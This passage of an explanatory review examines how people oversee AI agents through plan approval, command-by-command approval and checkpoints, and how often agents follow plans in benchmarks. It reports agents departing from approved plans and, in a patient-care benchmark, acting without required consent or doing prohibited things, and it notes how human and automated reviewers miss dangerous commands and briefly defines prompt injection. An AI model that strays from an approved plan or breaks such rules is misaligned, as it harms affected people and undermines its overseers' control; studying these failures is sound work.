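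The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. Even with a fully correct plan, it got 235 of 717 jobs wrong, and many of those were the trip to Japan. A current model would almost certainly do better, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the findings about human judgement may hold for longer.

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each of the three flawed ones. Counting all of this as misplaced trust is somewhat harsh, since the flawed credit card plan led to the right result 78% of the time when the agent ran by itself. The currency plan is the clearest case of misplaced trust, because it never worked, yet 80% and 89% of participants in the two groups that couldn't edit it trusted it.

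Half of the six plans were flawed, so a person who trusted every plan without reading it would have judged 50% of them correctly. The two groups that couldn't edit scored 51% and 50%. The groups that could edit also averaged 50%, which suggests working on a plan didn't make people better at judging it. He and colleagues attributed the misplaced trust to the plans' plausibility, since every plan had a clear structure and covered most of what the user wanted. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

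People who edited plans also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and they were less confident in the plans. They had little at stake, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. A manager whose customers are in the database would have more reason to read closely.

### Asking what the plan assumes

A product could make people read a plan more carefully by asking them a question about it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such questions with 214 people, who reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up meeting minutes. For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft based on it. GPT-4o had produced both in advance, so everyone reviewed the same text. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft.

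One group answered the "Assumptions" question, in which they chose a step and worked out what the AI must have assumed when writing it. They could pick from several answers or write their own. A second group answered the "WhatIf" question, in which they named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

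In the customer database example, the two questions can make a reviewer think of different problems. If asked what step 1 assumes, a manager might answer that a customer who hasn't logged in for 24 months is inactive, and then remember the large client that never logs in. If asked for the most critical step, the same manager would probably name the deletion and think about what happens if it stops halfway. That is useful to consider, but it wouldn't keep the large client's record from being deleted.

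To measure overreliance, Ghosh and colleagues had participants write feedback on the plan and draft after answering their question, then compared the feedback with the planted errors. A person who accepted flawed work counted as overreliant on that task. The Assumptions group overrelied least often and the WhatIf group most often, and the difference was statistically significant. Neither group differed significantly from the people who got no question. The paper's claim that asking about assumptions reduced overreliance therefore goes beyond its evidence, because the WhatIf question could have produced the same difference by increasing overreliance.

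The main text says that the Assumptions group was the most accurate, but the appendix gives that group the lowest accuracy, 33%, compared with 52% for people who got no question. The appendix figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks. The appendix also has people doing better on the flawed tasks, while the main text says they did worse. Coding right answers as wrong ones in the appendix would explain both reversals, but that is a guess, and the result deserves limited weight until the researchers clear it up.

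The Assumptions question might still work better, for a plausible reason. Ghosh and colleagues argue that assumptions are already embedded in each step, so a reader can find them by comparing the step with the task. To answer a what-if question, the reader has to imagine a different course of events and follow its effects through the rest of the plan. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking it. The Assumptions question led this person back to a step that seemed to rely on information missing from the source material.

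The paper reports that users found the WhatIf question more helpful, but its figures don't clearly support this. In the main experiment, people rated the combination of both questions highest, and their ratings of the two single questions didn't differ significantly. Six of the 12 interviewees preferred Assumptions and four preferred WhatIf. Those who liked WhatIf said imagining a failure exposed weak points in the plan, while others found it tiring or distracting. People can easily mistake the effort of answering a question for progress in finding errors, so a company shouldn't choose between such prompts by asking users which they prefer.

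This experiment also differs from plan approval because participants saw the plan together with a finished draft. Five of the 12 interviewees focused on the draft first. Someone who has only a plan can't skip ahead to the result, so a question about the plan might have a larger effect if asked before execution.

Software can also list the assumptions itself. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the record of an agent that operates a computer. With an ordinary list of steps and summaries, they missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. This may be because reading a list of assumptions doesn't force a person to look at the task again the way working them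 out does.

### Approving one command at a time

The largest experiment tested action approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding project and approved or refused the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

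Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. An automated classifier, a model that examines each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

The human check would also have added little to the automated one. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught around 16. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been especially hard for people to catch too, so having a person approve whatever the classifier lets through may provide less protection than it appears to.

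About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but it could also reflect differences between the testers, because each saw only one dangerous command and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the timing. If careful testers tended to have shorter sessions, the late group would contain a larger share of careless ones, and the refusal rate would fall even if nobody got tired.

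People may stop reading out of confidence in the agent as well as fatigue. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) tended to step back as they became more confident in an agent. After 50 harmless requests, it is reasonable to expect the next one to be harmless.

The earlier cost calculation, applied to single commands, shows how much a drop in scrutiny can matter. Suppose one command in a thousand would cause $2,000 of damage, and reading each request takes ten seconds of a developer's time, worth 17 cents. A developer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands prevents an expected 27 cents of damage per request, which is 10 cents more than the reading costs. If the catch rate falls to 5%, the reading prevents only 10 cents of damage and no longer covers its cost.

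There is reason for some caution about this result. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, in the announcement that made the classifier the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a mistake couldn't hurt them. The announcement also doesn't give the experiment's false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

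The 13.6% figure doesn't apply to plans. A plan usually arrives once, at a natural pause, instead of interrupting the work dozens of times. Claude Code's users also reject plans much more often than single commands.

People can also do much better at action approval than these testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions in areas such as email, travel and purchases. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, and another left the decisions to an automated reviewer. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private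 information.

The standing rules, a simple form of bounded delegation, gave the least protection. The group that used them blocked about 40% of the excessive actions. People asked to approve each action blocked 20 percentage points more, and the automated reviewer blocked about 14 points more.

The rules failed mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them during the day. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them up. The three arrangements differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why people with rules approved more of what they saw. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected.

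In the simulated day, people asked to approve each action blocked roughly 60% of the excessive ones, while participants in the coding study blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The two studies had very different tasks, participants, and frequencies of bad requests. More than a third of the actions in the simulated day were excessive, so participants had good reason to keep reading. Users have much less reason to do so when an agent rarely does anything wrong, so experiments with many planted errors may make human review look better than it would be in ordinary use.

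### When to check during a long job

Someone who doesn't want to approve every action can check the work at a few points instead. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out where those points should be. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for five tasks each. When the result looked wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, checked each step until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

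Their model finds the checkpoints that minimise the expected time for all this. It assumes that a wrong step spoils every step after it. Let i be the last step that the person knows is right and j the step where the next check takes place. A check takes time C, inspecting one step takes D, explaining a correction takes F, and redoing one step takes R. V(k) is the shortest expected time for finishing the job once everything up to step k is right. If these times are the same for every step, the expected time is:

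> C + P(no error up to j) × V(j) + the sum, for each step m from i + 1 to j, of P(first error at m) × [(m − i)D + F + (j − m + 1)R + V(m − 1)]

The part in square brackets is the work and waiting caused by an error at step m. The person inspects every step from the last good one up to m, explains the correction, and waits for the agent to redo everything from m to j. The job then continues from step m − 1. There is always a check at the end, so the program starts there and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint for each earlier step.

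In this invented example, an agent does a job of eight steps and gets each step right 90% of the time. Each check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 seconds, and redoing a step takes 20 seconds. The table leaves out the time for the first run, which is the same in every case, and the time for explaining corrections, which doesn't affect the choice of schedule.

| When the person checks | Expected time for checks and repairs |
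|---|---|
| Only at the end | 115 seconds |
| After every step | 111 seconds |
| After steps 3, 6 and 8 | 79 seconds |

The last schedule is best for these numbers. If the agent got each step right 99% of the time, a single check at the end would be best, because each extra check would take more time than it saved.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people from a university community, using a simulated agent that made scripted errors. Participants supervised the agent on shopping, image editing and a cooking game, in jobs of eight to 16 steps. They supervised each kind of job twice, once with checks at the points the model selected and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

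The extra checks shortened the job by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and about 2% when it made it in the middle, but lengthened the job by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Reviewing a plan has the best chance of catching an early misunderstanding, so approving a plan could capture part of this benefit before the agent does any work. However, the experiment didn't include a group that reviewed a plan.

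The model assumes that a check always reveals an error if there is one, but even in the small study that inspired it, people failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials. In the main experiment, six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to expect one.

Other evidence suggests that this assumption is too optimistic. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and looked at the output, but never produced the evidence that would have revealed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. If people often miss errors, an extra checkpoint saves less time than the model predicts, and it may leave them wrongly certain that the work so far is correct.

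The model also measures losses only in time. If the agent emails the wrong customers at step 2, a check after step 3 comes too late, however quickly the agent can redo the step. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other kinds of loss and requiring a check for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. They also see their model as a way to decide when to use controls that some systems already have. Magentic-UI, for example, lets people pause the agent, reject a plan or approve particular steps.

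### A plan mode compared with no plan

The closest thing to a direct test of plan approval against goal delegation is *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026). Kumar, Dutta and colleagues built a plan mode for an agent in Microsoft Excel and had 24 people use it for one task and the ordinary agent for another. The ordinary agent started work immediately. In plan mode, the agent could only read the spreadsheet. It asked clarifying questions, presented a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps, and then waited for the user to press a button. Both versions ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model than GPT-3.5-turbo.

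The tasks were open-ended, such as making a household budget or choosing a holiday from a large table of destinations. People took an average of 10.4 minutes with plan mode and 8.8 minutes without it. With plan mode, they spent less of the conversation correcting finished work, and the agent generated about a third less text, which makes it cheaper to run. The finished spreadsheets had similar features in both cases, and people were about equally satisfied with them, but they preferred plan mode on almost every question about their experience with the agent.

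Most of the benefit seems to have come from the agent's questions. It asked 99, and users answered 88. On average, users stated 4.1 requirements per task in reply to questions and 0.7 after reading the plan. Only 10 of the 24 users asked for any change to the first plan, and two edited its steps directly, although 14 spoke positively about being able to edit it. A person may read "remove inactive accounts" in a plan without thinking about what "inactive" means, but has to think about it if the agent asks.

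If this is right, an agent that asked good questions and then started work might provide much of what people like about plan approval. The experiment can't confirm this, because everyone who got a plan also got the questions. It also provides little evidence about safety, because Kumar and colleagues planted no errors in the plans and a poor holiday spreadsheet does no harm. Participants got a longer introduction to plan mode than to the ordinary agent. The researchers work for Microsoft, which has since added a plan mode to the product.

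### The missing comparison

There doesn't appear to be a published experiment in which experts do their own work with a current model, sometimes approving a plan and sometimes delegating the goal. Newer studies mostly cover other decisions. For example, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four ways of presenting a single action to the person who must approve it.

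Using experts on their own work could change the results in either direction. A manager who deals with the large client every week might notice its name at once, which a crowdworker couldn't do. But the manager might also be busier and more used to the agent, and so quicker to accept. Current models also make fewer mistakes, so researchers would need to follow many jobs to see enough natural errors, or plant some and accept that people may become unusually alert.

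A useful experiment would randomly assign real jobs to plan approval or delegation and let the agent ask the same questions in both cases, so that any difference came from the plan. It would have to measure the reviewers' time, any harm discovered weeks later, and whether people liked the arrangement.

Existing records could provide a cheaper but weaker test. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), which examines plans that developers store alongside open-source code, calls the effect of these plans on outcomes the most pressing open question. It proposes comparing changes made with and without a plan in one large project, to see how quickly developers accept each change and how often they later undo it. The comparison would adjust for the author and the size of the change. Even with this adjustment, planning could look harmful when it helped, because developers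 probably write plans for the changes they expect to be difficult.

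## Benchmark tests of whether agents follow plans

Correcting a flaw in a plan achieves nothing if the agent ignores the correction. In the earlier $2,000 example, the agent had to follow at least 62.5% of corrections for the review to pay for itself. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring, can help show whether agents are likely to reach that rate, because researchers can compare a plan with a record of every action the agent took.

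In some of these tests the agent gets a plan that someone else wrote, and in others it writes its own. Both matter for plan approval, because the agent normally writes the plan but also has to follow any changes the reviewer makes. An agent might reliably follow its own five steps for the customer database and still overlook the line the manager added about the large client. None of the studies below tested the same model on the same plan both as its own and as someone else's, so they can't show how much difference authorship makes.

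### A score for plan compliance

In the largest test, the researchers supplied the plans. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, software that lets a language model fix reported bugs in real programming projects. The runs used four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Most of the bugs came from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

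SWE-agent's standard instructions include a plan with four phases:

1. Navigation: find and read the relevant code.
2. Reproduction: write a test that fails because of the fault.
3. Patch: edit the code.
4. Validation: rerun that test, and write new ones, to check the edit.

Nothing forces the model to follow the standard plan. Liu and colleagues compared it with seven variants. One had no plan at all, two left out a phase (reproduction or validation), and two added a step (running the project's existing tests or writing a summary at the end). Another put the patch before reproduction, and the last repeated the standard plan every five steps.

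To score a run, software labels each action with a phase. Opening a file is navigation, for example, while a new test is reproduction if it comes before the first edit to the code and validation if it comes after. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand and agreed almost perfectly with the software. The score then combines three measures, each at most 1:

> Phase compliance = planned phases that occur at least once ÷ planned phases
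>
> Order compliance = the largest number of planned phases that first occur in the planned order ÷ planned phases
>
> Phase fidelity = planned phases ÷ (planned phases + unplanned kinds of action that occur)
>
> Plan compliance = ∛(phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)

The cube root makes the score a geometric mean, so a high value on one measure can't fully make up for a low value on another.

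In one run from the paper, the agent spent its first four steps writing and running tests before it explored the code, so reproduction began at step 1, navigation at step 5, the patch at step 8 and validation at step 10. All four planned phases occurred and no others did, so phase compliance and phase fidelity are both 1. At most three of the four followed the planned order (reproduction, patch and validation, for instance), so order compliance is 0.75. The run's score is ∛(1 × 0.75 × 1), or about 0.91, even though the patch didn't fix the fault.

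In another run, the agent went straight from reading to patching and then submitted its work. It skipped two of the four phases, which lowered both phase compliance and order compliance to 0.5 and the score to 0.63, so the formula penalises a skipped phase twice. It penalises additions less. An agent that follows the whole plan and also runs the project's existing tests scores 0.93, whether it runs them once or fifty times.

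### Skipped steps, missing steps and reminders

The four models departed from the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small usually went through all the phases in order but added unplanned actions. DeepSeek-V3 almost never acted outside the plan (its phase fidelity was 0.99) but often skipped or reordered phases. DeepSeek-R1 complied least. All except Devstral-small tended to skip the reproduction phase. GPT-5 mini mostly skipped it on easy faults, where the bug report probably already showed the location of the problem, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

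GPT-5 mini's departures from the plan look reasonable, and they make it harder to tell whether following a plan helps. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan significantly more closely on the faults they fixed than on those they didn't, while DeepSeek-V3 showed no significant difference. GPT-5 mini, if anything, followed the plan slightly more closely when it failed, which makes sense if it followed the plan most closely on the hardest faults.

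A high compliance score doesn't prove that an agent was following the plan, because some agents take much the same steps without one. With no plan in its instructions, Devstral-small still mostly worked through the four phases, and GPT-5 mini went through most of them, while the DeepSeek models usually just read the code and patched it. All four models fixed fewer faults without the plan, but the drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, whose usual behavior already resembled it.

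The most worrying result for plan approval is that agents can do worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. When Liu and colleagues removed only the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini did less reproduction than with no plan and fixed notably fewer faults. Without the validation phase, GPT-5 mini did much worse because it tended to submit patches without finding and correcting its mistakes. Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan does more damage than no plan, and their bad plans were sensible ones with a phase missing, which a reviewer could easily approve. By the same logic, a plan for the customer database with no backup step might be more dangerous than the one-line goal, because an agent that would otherwise have made a copy may now skip it.

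DeepSeek-R1 also did very badly with the altered plans, but this is weaker evidence that the plans were harmful, because its errors suggest that the model is fragile more than that the plans were at fault. With the reproduction phase removed, it wrote tool calls in the wrong format in 349 cases, and the repeated errors ended the run. It did the same in 413 cases when the plan merely asked for a summary at the end.

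A complete plan can also do harm. Without a plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 faults that it failed to fix with one. The range falls to between 4 and 16 after excluding faults on which repeated runs gave different results. In the cases Liu and colleagues read, the standard plan led the agent to write an incorrect test for reproducing the fault, and the agent then got stuck repeatedly patching the code and failing the test. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though Liu and colleagues warn that the model may have seen the answer in training.

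The models also responded differently when the plan put steps in an unusual order. When told to patch the fault before reproducing it, DeepSeek-V3 often did so, while Devstral-small kept reproducing it first. Liu and colleagues interpret this as agents preferring a workflow that works over the one they were given. Changing the order was sensible here, but a manager whose plan puts a backup before a deletion would want the agent to keep to that order.

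Repeating the plan every five steps raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance and left the other three models' about the same, but all four fixed more faults. The reminders probably help because file contents and error messages accumulate during a run and weaken the plan's influence. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for this effect inside the model. They had an agent write a plan, then replayed its actions with and without the exchange that had produced the plan, and compared the model's internal state just before each action. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was about a quarter as large at the second action after the plan as at the first. This drop doesn't show that the model had forgotten the plan, because the comparison also picks up other factors, such as the length of the conversation. In an exploratory test with Qwen3, the difference grew over time.

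Mehta and Datta also found a limit to what reminders can do. They deleted older messages from the agent's history, as the software around an agent often must during a long job. Success on household tasks in a text simulation fell from 56.7% to 22.0%. Keeping the plan while deleting the rest gave 20.7%, and adding reminders gave 24.7%. Neither remedy came close to restoring the original success rate, though they report no margins of error. A plan can't replace the record of what has happened so far. For example, an agent might still see the step "delete the selected accounts" but have lost the message saying that the backup failed. It would then destroy the data by following the plan.

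Liu and colleagues repeated their tests on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose faults the models are less likely to have seen in training. Compliance was 13% lower on average. The agents gave up early on reproducing the fault, and the DeepSeek models often went back and forth between reading and patching without reaching validation. The comparison covers only 31 faults, each of which at least one model could fix, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

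### Plans the agent wrote itself

Oota and colleagues tested the looser hybrid described earlier, in which a model writes a plan and then receives it back as text while working in a reactive loop. They ran three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on four benchmarks: ALFWorld (the household simulation Mehta and Datta also used), SWE-bench Verified, and two sets of website tasks, Mind2Web and WebArena. A program matched the steps of each plan to the agent's actions. A run counted as following its plan only if every step the program could score happened in the declared order, though the agent could take other actions in between.

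According to the paper's abstract, 22% to 45% of runs on three of the benchmarks kept to their plans, but the minimum in the underlying table is 12%, for Gemma on SWE-bench. On the fourth benchmark, WebArena, the range is 42% to 68% in the table and about 66% to 69% in the main text. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion that, in ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, most runs departed from the plan the model had just written.

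Longer plans fared worse. The next table shows how often DeepSeek-V4 kept to plans of different lengths.

| Steps in the plan | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 | 53% | 73% | 33% | 85% |
| 4–5 | 37% | 39% | 26% | 69% |
| 6–7 | 21% | 31% | 16% | 64% |
| 8–10 | 0% | 10% | 21% | 45% |
| Over 10 | 0% | 6% | 0% | 25% |

Some of these cells cover few runs, including those for the longest plans on ALFWorld and SWE-bench.

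The decline is partly because longer plans have more steps at which an agent can deviate. If an agent carries out each step as declared 80% of the time, regardless of the plan's length, it will keep to 41% of four-step plans, 21% of seven-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans. The Mind2Web figures are close to that pattern, so they don't show that the agent is less likely to carry out each step of a longer plan as declared.

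The decline on ALFWorld was too steep for this explanation. Gemma kept to about half of its plans with four or five steps but only 5% of those with six or seven. Most of its longer plans also broke the task into subgoals and the subgoals into smaller steps. It kept to fewer than 1% of plans structured this way, compared with 49% of its ordinary step-by-step plans. Longer plans probably also go with harder tasks, so length may not be the main cause.

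Extra detail in a plan lowers the risk in execution only if the agent follows it, and each added step is another chance for the agent to deviate.

### Executors built for the plan

Oota and colleagues also built a separate executor for each of four kinds of plan, so that the plan controlled the order of work instead of just sitting in the conversation. These are the success rates for DeepSeek-V4:

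| How the agent worked | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive loop with no plan | 44% | 38% | 46% |
| Reactive loop with its plan as text | 48% | 36% | 47% |
| Fixed plan, never revised | 56% | 37% | 37% |
| One step at a time, revising the rest if needed | 63% | 40% | 39% |
| Subgoals passed to separate workers | 84% | 44% | 54% |
| Several rival plans, with the best result kept | 92% | 40% | 58% |

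Giving the reactive loop a plan as text made little difference, but the best executors raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. Oota and colleagues take this as evidence that a plan needs a matching executor. That seems right, but the gains don't apply directly to plan approval.

The 92% came from generating roughly three plans per task, trying each from a fresh start, and having a model judge pick the best attempt. Extra attempts explain only a small part of the gain, since three tries with a plain reactive loop and the same judge reached 53%. But the method needs an environment that can be reset. To use it for deleting inactive customers, a company would have to run each attempt on a separate copy of its database.

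The fixed plan is the closest match to an approval that binds the agent, and its gains were much smaller. It raised success by 8 percentage points on ALFWorld and by about 1 on SWE-bench, but lowered it by 10 on WebArena. A plan written before the agent has seen the website presumably contains wrong guesses about it, and an executor that never revises the plan can't correct them. Most of the improvement in the table came from designs that kept revising the plan, divided up the work or tried rival plans. In these designs, a plan that a person approved at the start would be a draft or one of several candidates.

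The best executor on SWE-bench, which passed subgoals to workers, left most of its plan undone. It declared nearly 14 steps per task, finished 16% of them before it reached the limit on actions, and completed the entire plan in only 0.5% of tasks. It still fixed 44% of the faults, so many of its successes must have come from unfinished plans. An auditor who checked only whether every step had happened would mark nearly all of its successful runs as failures.

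In the same study, a separate model rated each ALFWorld plan from 0 to 3 after seeing only the goal, the available tools and the plan, which is roughly what a human reviewer sees. The ratings had almost no relation to whether the agent succeeded, with correlations no larger than 0.18. The plans DeepSeek-V4 wrote for the reactive loop averaged 2.84 and led to success 48% of the time, while its rival plans averaged 2.53 and led to success about 91% of the time. Most ratings were high, which leaves little room for a correlation, and a person might judge better than a model. Still, the result fits with the experiment by He and colleagues, where most people trusted a plausible currency plan that never worked.

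### Swapping the priority in a plan

A good test of whether an agent follows a plan has to include steps the agent wouldn't have taken out of habit. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) used pairs of plans that differed only in which of two pieces of information the agent should look up first. The 160 tasks came from simulated shops, airlines, and travel and office software. In each task, the agent could usefully look up the information in either order without changing any records. In one travel task, for example, one plan began with hotels' ratings and the other with their prices.

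The main test used GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, and each run ended once the agent had made its choice. In the shop tasks, Luna looked up A first in 90.9% of runs with the A-first plan, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with the B-first plan. Swapping the priority therefore changed its behaviour by 90.6 percentage points, but removing the A-first plan changed it by only 6.0. The two results are consistent because of how the effects add up:

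> Effect of swapping = effect of removing the A-first plan + (A first with no plan − A first with the B-first plan)
>
> 90.6 = 6.0 + 84.6

Luna would usually have started with A without a plan, so the A-first plan could make little difference. Luna followed the B-first plan even though it went against this tendency.

Across the two models and three settings, swapping the priority changed how often the agent chose A by 67 to 99 points. Removing the A-first plan changed it by 6 to 24 points, while removing the B-first plan changed how often the agent chose B by 49 to 100. A researcher who tested only the A-first plan might wrongly conclude that plans have little effect on these agents. A manager who watched an agent comply with ten plans that all matched what it would have done anyway could make the opposite mistake and overestimate their effect. Neither would know what the agent does when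 a plan differs from its default behavior.

Li and colleagues then showed that an agent's default choice can be arbitrary. In shop and airline tasks, they reversed the list of a customer's orders or reservations and changed nothing else. Without a plan, this shifted the share of runs in which the agent started with the same record by 63 to 98 points. With a plan, swapping the plan's priority still changed the choice by 97 to 100 points, whichever way the list was sorted. An agent given only a goal may therefore act differently depending on how a table is sorted, and stating a priority can remove that dependence. This is good evidence that instructions make an agent more predictable. It's less clear that a whole plan is needed, because a single sentence stating the priority had nearly as much effect in most of these tests. Someone who cares about one choice could delegate the goal and add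 a sentence about that choice.

Even a clear plan didn't make behaviour fully repeatable. Li and colleagues ran each plan twice with identical inputs, and the outcomes differed in 0% to 18% of cases, depending on the model, the setting and the plan. Reviewers can't remove this unpredictability by reading a plan more carefully. The chance of a difference also grows over a long job. If two runs had a 5% chance of differing at each of ten independent choices, they would match throughout only about 60% of the time.

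These results give a rough idea of whether agents follow corrections. A reviewer who changed "A first" to "B first" would have got B first in 67% to 100% of runs, depending on the group. Every group is above the 62.5% that the earlier example required, the two lowest only just. But the choice came early in the task and required no extra work from the agent. Agents might well be less likely to follow a correction to step 15 of a long plan, or one that makes the job harder.

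Following the priority didn't clearly improve the final result. Li and colleagues added Gemini 3.8 Flash as a third model and ran 40 tasks to the end, for 1,080 runs in all. Success rates ranged from 19 points lower to 8 points higher than with no plan. In the shop and airline tasks, none of the changes was clearly different from zero. The largest fall, from 100% to 81%, came from only 12 tasks in travel, office and banking software.

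### Useful and harmful departures

In the hotel task, Luna asked for prices first in every run, although the plan put ratings first. This was harmless because Luna needed both to choose a hotel. A compliance score counts this departure the same as any other, which can be seriously misleading when some steps matter much more than others.

The customer database example shows how misleading a score can be. Suppose each of the five approved steps counts as a phase in Liu and colleagues' formula, and each action counts towards only one step. The third column applies Oota and colleagues' stricter rule, which requires every step to happen in order.

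| What the agent does | Compliance score | Every step in order? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects the accounts and leaves out unpaid invoices in one query | 0.86 | No | The right accounts are gone |
| Skips the backup | 0.86 | No | No copy exists |
| Leaves out accounts with unpaid invoices after the backup, not before | 0.93 | No | The backup has a few extra accounts |
| Deletes the accounts before the backup | 0.93 | No | The backup is empty |
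| Selects accounts with no login for 24 weeks, not 24 months | 1.00 | Yes | Thousands of active customers are gone |

A harmless shortcut gets the same score as a missing backup, and the worst outcome gets a perfect score. The strict rule fails the first four cases and passes the fifth. Phase labels can't catch the error in the fifth case because it happens within a step that the agent performed at the right time and with the right kind of action. A finer comparison could catch it, but only if the approved plan specified the query or listed the accounts.

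People also find it hard to tell whether an agent followed a plan. Oota and colleagues had 100 ALFWorld runs judged by two people, who agreed on 71. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.35, where 1 is perfect. The matching program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. A company that wants to hold an agent or its supplier to a written plan could expect similar disputes.

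Sometimes it isn't clear which text is the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied real coding sessions, most of them with Claude Code. In the 535 sessions where the agent both kept a task list and described its next steps in prose, the overlap between the two scored only 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. They explain that the list usually comes early and covers the whole request, while the prose comes after the agent has read some code and covers the next few steps. An agent could therefore depart from one while following the other exactly.

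A test can wrongly record a departure from a plan if it misreads the agent's stated decision. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) compared the moves a model said it would make in a poker simulation with the moves it made. When software guessed the intended move from the model's free text, 22% to 26% of moves seemed to contradict it. When the model had to state its decision on a labelled line, fewer than 2% did. The free text often mentioned several options, and the software picked the wrong one. For the same reason, plans with numbered, specific steps should be easier to check, whether by a rule-based program or a model judge.

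Newer models still depart from their instructions in harmful ways. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients and must follow procedural rules. These rules are closer to the limits of bounded delegation than to a list of steps. Agents achieved everything required in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of those. They acted without a necessary permission in 164, most often the patient's consent, and did something the rules prohibited in 88. GPT-5.6 Terra broke a rule in 14% of its otherwise successful runs, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did so in 40%. Across all models, the share of otherwise successful runs with a broken rule rose from 11% in the simplest settings to 45% in the hardest. These departures matter even when the outcome is right, because sending out a patient's records without consent harms the patient in a way the outcome doesn't show.

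Complaints from users also suggest that agents depart from plans too readily. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 11.5% of user reports about failed delegation involved an agent leaving the expected course, such as a plan agreed with the user. Only 0.5% involved an agent that failed to adapt when circumstances changed. But users have little reason to report a departure that helped, and few of today's agents have to stick to a plan, so they have little opportunity to be too rigid. If companies start binding agents to approved plans, complaints about rigidity will probably become more common.

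Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a warning signal during a run rather than maximising it, because strict compliance is neither necessary nor always helpful. The signal has to separate the departures that matter from the rest, and the person approving the plan could help by marking the parts that must not change. In the customer database, these might be the 24-month rule, the exclusion of unpaid invoices, and a working backup before any deletion. The agent could then combine queries or reorder its reading without triggering a warning, and the manager would hear about a skipped backup before any accounts were deleted.

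It is hard to say how well these figures describe the best current agents. Liu and colleagues used models from 2025, Oota and colleagues used fairly small ones, and Li and colleagues used newer models but mainly tested a single early choice. Stronger models may follow instructions more reliably, as GPT-5.6 Terra's lower rate of broken rules suggests. They may also depart from a plan more often for good reasons, as GPT-5 mini seems to have done on easy faults, and this would lower their compliance scores.

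## Tests of plans enforced by software

Nothing stopped the models in those benchmarks from departing from their plans. Software can prevent this by running only the steps in the plan, as Terraform does with a saved plan file. Most research on doing this with language models comes from computer security, where the purpose is to defend agents against *prompt injection*, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. A model receives its user's request and the text of the email as a single stream. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) states that there is no known way to make a model reliably follow instructions in one part of the stream and ignore those in another.

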